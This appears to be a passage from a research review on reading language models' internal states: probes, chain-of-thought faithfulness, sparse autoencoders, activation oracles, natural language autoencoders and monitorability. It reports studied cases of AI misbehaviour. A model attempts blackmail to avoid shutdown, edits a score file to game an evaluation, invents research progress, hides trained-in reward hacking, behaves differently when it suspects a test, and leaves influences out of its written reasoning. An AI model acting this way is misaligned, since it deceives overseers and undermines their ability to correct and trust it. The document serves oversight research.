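| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The first two methods are external because they use only the model's output probabilities, while the probe is internal. For the second method, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer and asked whether it was correct. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a higher average K than every external one. Here the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, even though it gave every answer a probability below a half.

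Gekhman and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Gemma, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these subjects because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they drew 1,000 answers, had another model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model could already answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each, so that the probe had to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than one question from another.

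The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question. Its K was higher by 40 per cent on average, by 57 per cent for Gemma and by only 14 per cent for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods, including the model's probability of writing an answer, adjusted for the answer's length. Their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, so a better way of questioning the model might narrow the gap.

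For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent, the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one after the researchers added it to the list. Counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent lowers the figure to 7.2 per cent. How surprising this is depends on the number of wrong answers. Random scores would put a single right answer first one time in five if there were four wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, and about once in 200 if there were 200.

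The probe can identify such an answer but cannot generate it. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent for the model's default answers. When the correct answers were added to the lists, accuracy reached 32.0 per cent.

### A verdict lost at the last step

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) later traced the point at which a model's answers lose the information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, they gave models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES every time.

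Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. When a model must choose between the two, it outputs YES if the margin is above zero. Suppose three valid conclusions have margins of 6, 5 and 4, and three invalid ones have margins of 3, 2 and 1. The model outputs YES for all six, but a margin threshold of 3.5 separates the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. The real margins followed the same pattern, but with some overlap between the two groups.

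| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of written answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

Moving the threshold raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Villuri and colleagues chose the new threshold using 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. The largest model instead lost accuracy because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO.

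Comparing the margin with a linear probe distinguishes three causes of an uninformative answer. If the margin ranks the conclusions well, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the model has computed the verdict but its final layer doesn't pick it up. If neither does, the model has no verdict that a linear probe can find. In a second task, the smallest model had to say whether a described route ended at a given point on a grid. On longer routes the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, so the model had almost no verdict that either could detect.

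Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the logits. That holds for their task but doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares answers to the same question, so neither adding a constant to all their scores nor misplacing a threshold changes it. The tasks also differ, because a model judging a conclusion is given the conclusion, while a model naming a bus manufacturer must retrieve the name.

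Multiple-choice questions also supply the right answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found only a small gap between probes and the models' chosen answers on tests of knowledge, but a much larger one on tests of reasoning and bias. In one test of social bias, about half the questions don't give enough information to decide, so the right choice is "undetermined". Llama 3.1 8B chose it in 13 to 27 per cent of cases, while a probe on its activations chose it in 38 to 51 per cent.

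### Influences missing from written reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning can say far more than one that answers only YES or NO, yet it can still omit what led it to its answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated them with six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong answer. For example, he attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, or told the model that it had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times.

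Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of the influenced cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was 79.4 per cent for hints about illicitly obtained answers, 53.9 per cent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for the model's own supposed earlier choice. The number of active parameters explained little of the difference between models.

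These rates depend heavily on how strict the judge is. A second procedure, which accepted certain key phrases as sufficient, gave rates of 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor's opinion. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds would pass the second test but could fail the first. Young's hints were also more explicit than those in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose design he followed. He reports that they found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, compared with his own figure of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Some of the switches may not be due to the hint, because a model that changed to another option at random would pick the suggested one a third of the time.

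The newest comparable measurement uses cues about what the user would like to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues …*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue in the user's message or in a tool result (data returned by another program) revealed the user's leanings, either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails. The researchers measured how often the models' reasoning stated a decision to adapt to the user's preference when their answers matched it.

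All 15 models stated their decision to match a preference less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misreading the cues is unlikely to be the cause, since the 11 models that took a separate test identified the preference more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers also measured the share of all counted answers in which a model matched the preference without stating that decision. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between message and tool in this share by at most 7 points.

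However, Gema and colleagues could not confirm that the cue had caused each matching answer. Every scenario appeared with both opposing preferences, so a model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would match half of them, and the observed rates were between 43 and 58 per cent. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had not taken a side without a cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Part of the difference could therefore arise because cues from tools have less influence, in which case there was less influence to disclose.

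Omissions also occur without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give the same answer to opposite questions, such as "Is A longer than B?" and "Is B longer than A?", and justify it differently each time. Something other than the stated reasons must be producing at least one of the answers.

### Testing whether a model could have said it

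A probe does not show whether the model could have expressed the information the probe detects. An investigator can test this by changing the conditions one at a time.

The simplest change is to ask the model directly whether a proposed answer is correct. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, the replies ranked answers better than the models' probability of writing them did, for every model and type of question. If a model accepts the right answer and rejects wrong ones when it sees them, but writes a wrong one on its own, then it had the information but didn't express it. However, the questioner must already have the right answer to ask about.

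Drawing more samples removes that requirement. If an answer has probability p on each draw, the probability that it never appears in 1,000 draws is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent, so an answer that never appears is probably rarer than that. Because the softmax function gives every token some probability, a missing answer can show that the model is unlikely to produce it in a given number of samples, but not that it never could. Nor does finding the right answer show that the model knew it, since a model that guessed evenly among 50 names would almost certainly hit the right one in 1,000 tries. In *Inside-Out*, 44.3 per cent of the questions had a right answer among the samples, about twice the models' default accuracy, and Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these were guesses.

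A model may also need to reason at length before it can state a fact it holds. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that letting models reason first produced correct answers that were otherwise effectively unreachable, even for simple factual questions with no steps to work through. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that leading models encode nearly all the facts in their test but often fail to recall them, and that reasoning recovers a substantial share. For other kinds of question, a correct answer after reasoning is weaker evidence that the model already held it, because extra words also allow extra computation. When Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length about the logic problems, its accuracy rose to 90.2 per cent, but it may have worked out some of those verdicts only while reasoning.

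Changing the prompt can help where repeating it would not. When Villuri and colleagues reversed the order of the options, Qwen3-0.6B still answered YES to everything, and when they negated the question, its accuracy fell to 38 per cent. After four worked examples, it was right 81.4 per cent of the time, so the earlier failures did not show that the model was unable to express a verdict. The AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, while the average margin moved almost exactly to the threshold. This suggests that the examples mostly allowed the model to express a ranking it already had, rather than teaching it the task.

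The last option is to train the model to report the information, as researchers have done with injected concepts. For stored facts, the closest evidence comes from *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to make models better at retrieving what they had stored. This training rewards correct answers, not descriptions of an internal state. A test of this kind has to use facts that were absent from the new training, since the training may otherwise have supplied them. Success would show that the retrained model can express the information, but the original model might still be unable to, because training can create a new connection between stored information and the output.

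In Young's results, by a rough keyword count, models mentioned an influential hint in their reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time but in their final answer only 28.6 per cent of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. A model that has mentioned the hint in its reasoning can put it into words, so an inability to express it cannot explain why the answer leaves it out. However, mentioning a hint is easier than reporting its effect, because the model can read the hint in the prompt but would have to track what influenced its answer to report the effect accurately.

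### What a probe's success can mean

The main objection to probes is that the information may come from the probe rather than the model, or that the model may never use it. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any set of labels on 4,000 examples, even random ones. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 questions with two answers each, so a good fit to that data alone would not have shown that the model held the information.

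One safeguard is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trains a second probe to predict the labels. If the real probe is right 95 per cent of the time and the control probe 90 per cent, most of the real probe's success may reflect its ability to memorise. Villuri and colleagues used a related check, shuffling the labels within each type of argument, and found that the real probe did far better than chance.

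Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that a probe relies on clues in the text. A negated conclusion, for example, may sound implausible whatever the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so the conclusion alone provided much of the signal. For conclusions that swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, the AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.592, which is better evidence that the model had used the premises. In another experiment, models wrote their own conclusions, and ten simple features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used hidden states to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had stated it. They predicted this better than a simple classifier of the visible words, with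 an AUC of 0.758 against 0.641, but not clearly better than a language model trained to read the same text.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its own success on a question better than another model's activations do. On the full test sets, predictions from the other model's activations were generally about as good, partly because the models agreed in their successes and failures on roughly three-quarters or more of the questions. On questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for facts and none for mathematics. Much of what such probes detect is therefore the difficulty of the question, which other models' activations also reflect.

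A further test of a probe is whether it works on new data. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training data and, for questions about marriages, made sure that nobody the probe had trained on appeared as an answer in the test. Transfer to new kinds of task is harder. Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed at it, and did no better than scores based on logits when the new task needed a different skill. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They find that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, so a false answer based on a strong learned association produces hidden states much like those for a true answer. A probe can also pass a transfer test by relying on superficial clues. When Villuri and colleagues marked answers correct if they contained certain key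 words, their probes transferred well because the new data contained the same clues.

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To show that, a researcher has to intervene, as in the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" and changed the number of legs. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) intervenes by blocking attention to the key words of the question and measuring how a probe's prediction changes. This separates signals that depend on the question from signals that come from the answer alone, but it doesn't show what the model does with them. A fuller test would be to move the activation along the probe's direction w and check whether the model became more hesitant, changed its answer or began to check its work. Villuri and colleagues did not attempt this, and they describe their probes as correlational.

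Researchers can use a probe to detect differences in a model's activations between right and wrong answers, but the probe does not show whether the model itself uses those differences. Testing for self-monitoring therefore requires checking whether later parts of the network respond to them. If nothing does, the model's self-monitoring is no richer than its output, even though its activations contain more information.

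## Reading internal states from outside

Researchers use a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Engineers who investigate a model often have a vaguer question, such as why it gave a strange answer or whether it has an aim that isn't stated in its outputs. They can read every weight and activation, and can rerun the model with any of them changed. Unlike people who study brains, they can easily measure the internal state, but they have trouble working out what the numbers mean.

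### The decompiling problem

Sloman and Chrisley warned in 2003 that inferring a virtual machine's activity from its physical traces resembles decompiling a program, and that it may require concepts the investigators lack. A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a processor, and usually discards the names and comments. A decompiler works backwards from those instructions and can often produce a program that behaves the same way, but it can't restore the discarded names.

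Suppose a chess program tests whether the king is in check. In the compiled version, the same step tests whether the number at some memory address is zero. An investigator who plays chess could try different positions, see when the number changes and work out what it stands for. Someone who had never heard of chess could learn to predict the number perfectly without knowing what it represented.

Decompiling therefore involves dividing the machine's activity into meaningful units and describing those units in terms people understand. Both tasks are harder for a trained network, because nobody wrote a source program to check the result against. Among current tools, sparse autoencoders find the units first and leave them to be named later. The Jacobian lens starts from words and finds a direction for each. Models that read activations produce a description directly, without showing which units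 it is based on.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes one activation h and rewrites it as a sum of a few "features", chosen from a dictionary of directions that it learned in training:

h ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of feature j, zⱼ is its strength and b is a constant. The network is trained to rebuild h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, and the training doesn't specify what the features should mean. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label, such as "chocolate in recipes". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this labelling as the slowest stage and the point where the process becomes less reliable.

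Suppose an activation has components along three directions at right angles to each other: length 3 along a "Spanish" feature, 4 along a "recipe" feature, and 5 along a direction that the dictionary lacks. The two features account for 25 of the 50 units of squared length. The engineer can see that half is missing but can't tell from the labels what it contains.

There is no agreed list of a model's true features, so an autoencoder has no overall accuracy score. One test is to edit features and see whether the model's behaviour changes as their labels predict. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) copied the values of five features from one prompt into another that called for a different verb. With a standard autoencoder, this never changed GPT-2's preferred verb in 512 prompts. The best modified version succeeded in 9 per cent of cases on average. The result doesn't make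 the features meaningless, since the model may spread the information over more than five of them, but it does show that a tidy decomposition can fail to identify what the model uses.

### Models that answer questions about activations

In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, the task of answering questions in ordinary language about a model's activations, and trained a language model to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such readers on a wider range of examples. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. The engineer writes a question that contains placeholder tokens, and the program adds one activation from the model under study at each placeholder. If v is that activation and h is the oracle's own activation after its second layer, the new value is

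h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it also discards the length of v. Two activations that differ only in length look the same to the oracle.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions concerned a system prompt, others asked for a yes-or-no classification of a text, and the rest asked for the tokens just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, and the best earlier method that used the model's internals did so in 4 per cent. In another test, the models followed a coded instruction without revealing it. The oracle scored 59 per cent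 and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52 per cent.

Other results were weaker. The researchers trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracle answered questions about the person's favourite food and similar facts correctly about 14 per cent of the time for open-weight models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open-weight models got over 80 per cent right when asked directly, so the oracle missed most of what direct questions revealed.

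Oracles also give wrong answers without any sign of doubt, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that a language model's activations can predict whether its answer is correct, while its stated confidence has almost no predictive value. The paper finds the same gap between internal state and report in oracles, which were supposed to close it.

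An engineer who already has the transcript may learn nothing new even from a correct answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the word does not appear in the text.

The wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, then repeats the question with the options reversed, because oracles may favour the last option. A negative answer is also ambiguous, because an oracle may be unable to put into words something that the activation represents. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular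 concepts.

### Descriptions that lead back to the activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and for most internal states nobody knows the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the answers with a test of whether a description preserves the activation. One model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared error, L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

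FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training both models on summaries of text gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing in isolation. But the overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about the model's own processing is unknown.

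Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes such errors to the training, which never requires a description to rule out a false alternative. He tested one published autoencoder, using its own reconstructor as the judge. The right description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent rivals containing a single false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is about one and a half standard errors (of 6.7 points each) above chance and could be luck. With one autoencoder and 35 cases, the contrast between the two results matters more than the exact figure. The judge could also compare each description with the true activation, which a human reader could not do.

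The descriptions can still capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, and the second line ended with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. In a better test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't name any number, so it can't have worked just by making one word more likely.

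However good the verbaliser is, its descriptions can carry only limited information because they are under 500 tokens long. At the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, 500 tokens could hold 8,500 bits. If ordinary prose carries 3 bits per token, they would hold only 1,500, well below the 4,900 bits that Llama could use from a single vector. A full set of descriptions for a 1,000-token answer could run to half a million tokens and would cover only one layer.

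Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to save effort by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mainly at the start of the reply. It made fabricated information easier to find as long as the stretch was no longer than the fabricated passage, because the signal was present throughout that passage.

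They also tried rewarding the verbaliser for true claims and penalising it for false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, so they did it only in a short final phase, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate.

### Whether the readings add anything to the transcript

A tool that reads activations is useful to an engineer only if it reveals something that the transcript doesn't. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of an old book, with 32 wordings of each question. Under almost every wording, the model did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself, so its activations contained information that it was poor at reporting.

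Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone. The descriptions added usable information for Qwen but would have added much less for Opus.

The most discouraging result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and changed the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30.

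They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models under study, and results were similar with two other predictors. The tools' readings changed individual predictions, but the helpful readings were offset by others that misled the predictor or missed the relevant information. The readings usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions linked the two causally for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

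Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Their test covers one kind of knowledge, which an engineer can also get directly by changing the prompt and running the model again. Even so, the finding means that a reading can only suggest a cause, which an experiment has to confirm.

The tools do better when the aim is to find a hidden fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Haiku had learned to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Auditing agents had to find the common cause of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder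 could find it without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. They had features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, however, so it had also learned about the fictional study, and some of its descriptions might have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was reading. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants a lead, since the lead was correct, but it weakens the descriptions as evidence of what the model represented at that moment. The result also depended on the layer, since an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the connection to reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

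### The Jacobian lens in safety audits

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to audit Anthropic's models. The lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down the same day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", and also "fake" and "fictional".

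To test whether recognising the scenario as artificial affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with and without this change. The model wrote that it was being tested in 71 per cent of the unaltered runs and 3 per cent of the altered ones. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unaltered runs and in 13 (7 per cent) of the altered ones. The model therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test, but in most of the altered runs it still refused to blackmail anyone, usually on ethical grounds.

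The unaltered model wrote down its suspicion in 71 per cent of runs, so someone reading its reasoning would usually have noticed it too. The lens detected the suspicion earlier, and the intervention showed that it mattered.

In other audits, the output revealed less about the model's internal state. Claude Opus 4.5 received false search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them and reported invented research progress, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". When Claude Opus 4.6 edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored, the lens showed "manipulation". Gurnee and colleagues present six such scenarios but report a removal test only for the blackmail case. In the others, the words are evidence of what the model represented, but less certain evidence that those representations produced the behaviour.

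The lens also showed signs of aims that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In a model trained with the hidden aim of pleasing biased reward models, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of answers, even for prompts such as a multiplication problem. The lens showed neither word in a comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither in the trained model.

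A second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens ranked words such as "secretly", "trick" and "fraud" high at the start of this model's answers, but almost never did so for a comparison model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating itself. They could therefore reflect what the model had read about as well as what it was disposed to do. Gurnee and colleagues don't report testing what happens when the listed concepts are removed from either model, so their results show that the lens can help screen models but not that these concepts drove the models' behaviour.

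### What a vocabulary leaves out

Screening also depends on knowing which words to look for. The researchers chose "reward" and "bias" because they knew what the model's trainers had done. An auditor without that knowledge would see them among 23 other words, at one of many layers and positions, and might overlook them.

Concepts with no single-token name are even harder to find, because the lens shows them only in pieces, and an abstract idea may be spread thinly over many words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the vocabulary by forming longer candidates from the source text and a first-token clue, then scoring each against the activation. This helps only with concepts that have a name.

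Sloman and Chrisley's warning applies most directly to these unnamed concepts. If a model groups its own states in a way that people have no word for, the lens will show an odd mixture of words or nothing recognisable. A sparse autoencoder could at least isolate the group as feature 17 and show when it occurs. Some evidence suggests that the words are only approximations. In the early workspace layers, the autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space were amplified more strongly than the lens vectors, so they may be closer to the directions the model uses.

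Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, since line-break counting, for example, bypassed it. Finding nothing suspicious with the lens is therefore much weaker evidence than finding something suspicious.

### Relying on written reasoning

An overseer can read what a model writes before it answers without access to its weights. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued for this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). On hard tasks, a transformer may have to write out intermediate steps, because results from its last layers can return to its first only through text. An overseer could then see some of the reasoning that leads to a harmful action. Models also tend to reason aloud when they don't need to, but this habit offers less assurance. Korbak and colleagues consider such monitoring imperfect and fragile. Changes in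 training could make the text less informative, and models that reason in vectors might not produce it at all. They recommend that developers measure how well overseers can monitor each model and consider the results in decisions about training and release.

The argument is strongest when the model can't do the task without writing. It gives little assurance when a short influence, such as a hint or a user's preference, can affect the answer within a single pass through the network. Young and Gema and colleagues found many omissions in such cases.

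Evidence from Claude Opus 4.6 shows why an overseer might want to read both a model's internal states and its written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 16 evaluations for signs that the model knew it was being tested. They took descriptions of its internal state at 50 random tokens in each transcript and marked the transcript as aware if any description said so. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in ten evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. But in the blackmail evaluation, the written reasoning revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did, partly because the random tokens could fall outside the few sentences that mentioned it.

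The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed conditions that they expected to affect those beliefs. Making prompts more realistic did not increase measured awareness in any of 11 evaluations. Adding or subtracting a direction linked to being tested raised or lowered measured awareness as expected. These checks support the sign of the differences but not the percentages.

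The reliability of written reasoning can also change from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Astra's reasoning can still be useful to an overseer, but developers can't assume that a detection rate measured on an earlier model applies to Astra. They would have to repeat the measurement for each model.

### What a claim of transparency should specify

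A claim about what a model is thinking is hard to check unless it at least specifies the state (for example, whether the model represents the current conversation as a test), the layer and tokens involved, and the version of the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders still worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, with little loss of variance explained, but heavier training could require a new autoencoder.

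The claim should also identify the reader, because a developer may be able to see a state that a user can't. If the reader is another model, the claim also has to account for that model's errors.

How soon an overseer gets a reading determines what they can do with it. An alarm that arrives after an agent has deleted a file can help explain the deletion but can't prevent it. The Jacobian lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so it could run while the model works. A natural language autoencoder has to write a paragraph for each activation, so it is better suited to reviewing selected passages afterwards. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' full investigations, which repeatedly changed the prompt, cost one or two dollars each.

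Error rates should cover both missed states and false alarms, because when a state is rare, even a small false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a model conceals an aim in one conversation in 1,000, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of these conversations but also flags 4 per cent of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be right. The rule for combining readings also affects the false alarm rate. If a grader wrongly flags one description in 1,000 and a single flag is enough to raise an alarm, checking 50 descriptions per conversation gives a false alarm in about 5 per cent of conversations.

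Completeness is the hardest part to check. A description with a high reconstruction score may still leave out useful information. Bazzani and Mossing found that some kinds of useful information became less common in descriptions as reconstruction continued to improve. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that rebuilding a model's activations accurately may not reproduce its behaviour. A better check is to plant known states, such as secret words or trained-in aims, and count how many the reader finds without being told what to look for. If it found 40 out of 40, we could be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate for states of that kind was below about 7 per cent. The test could not measure the miss rate for states that people have no concepts for and so cannot plant.
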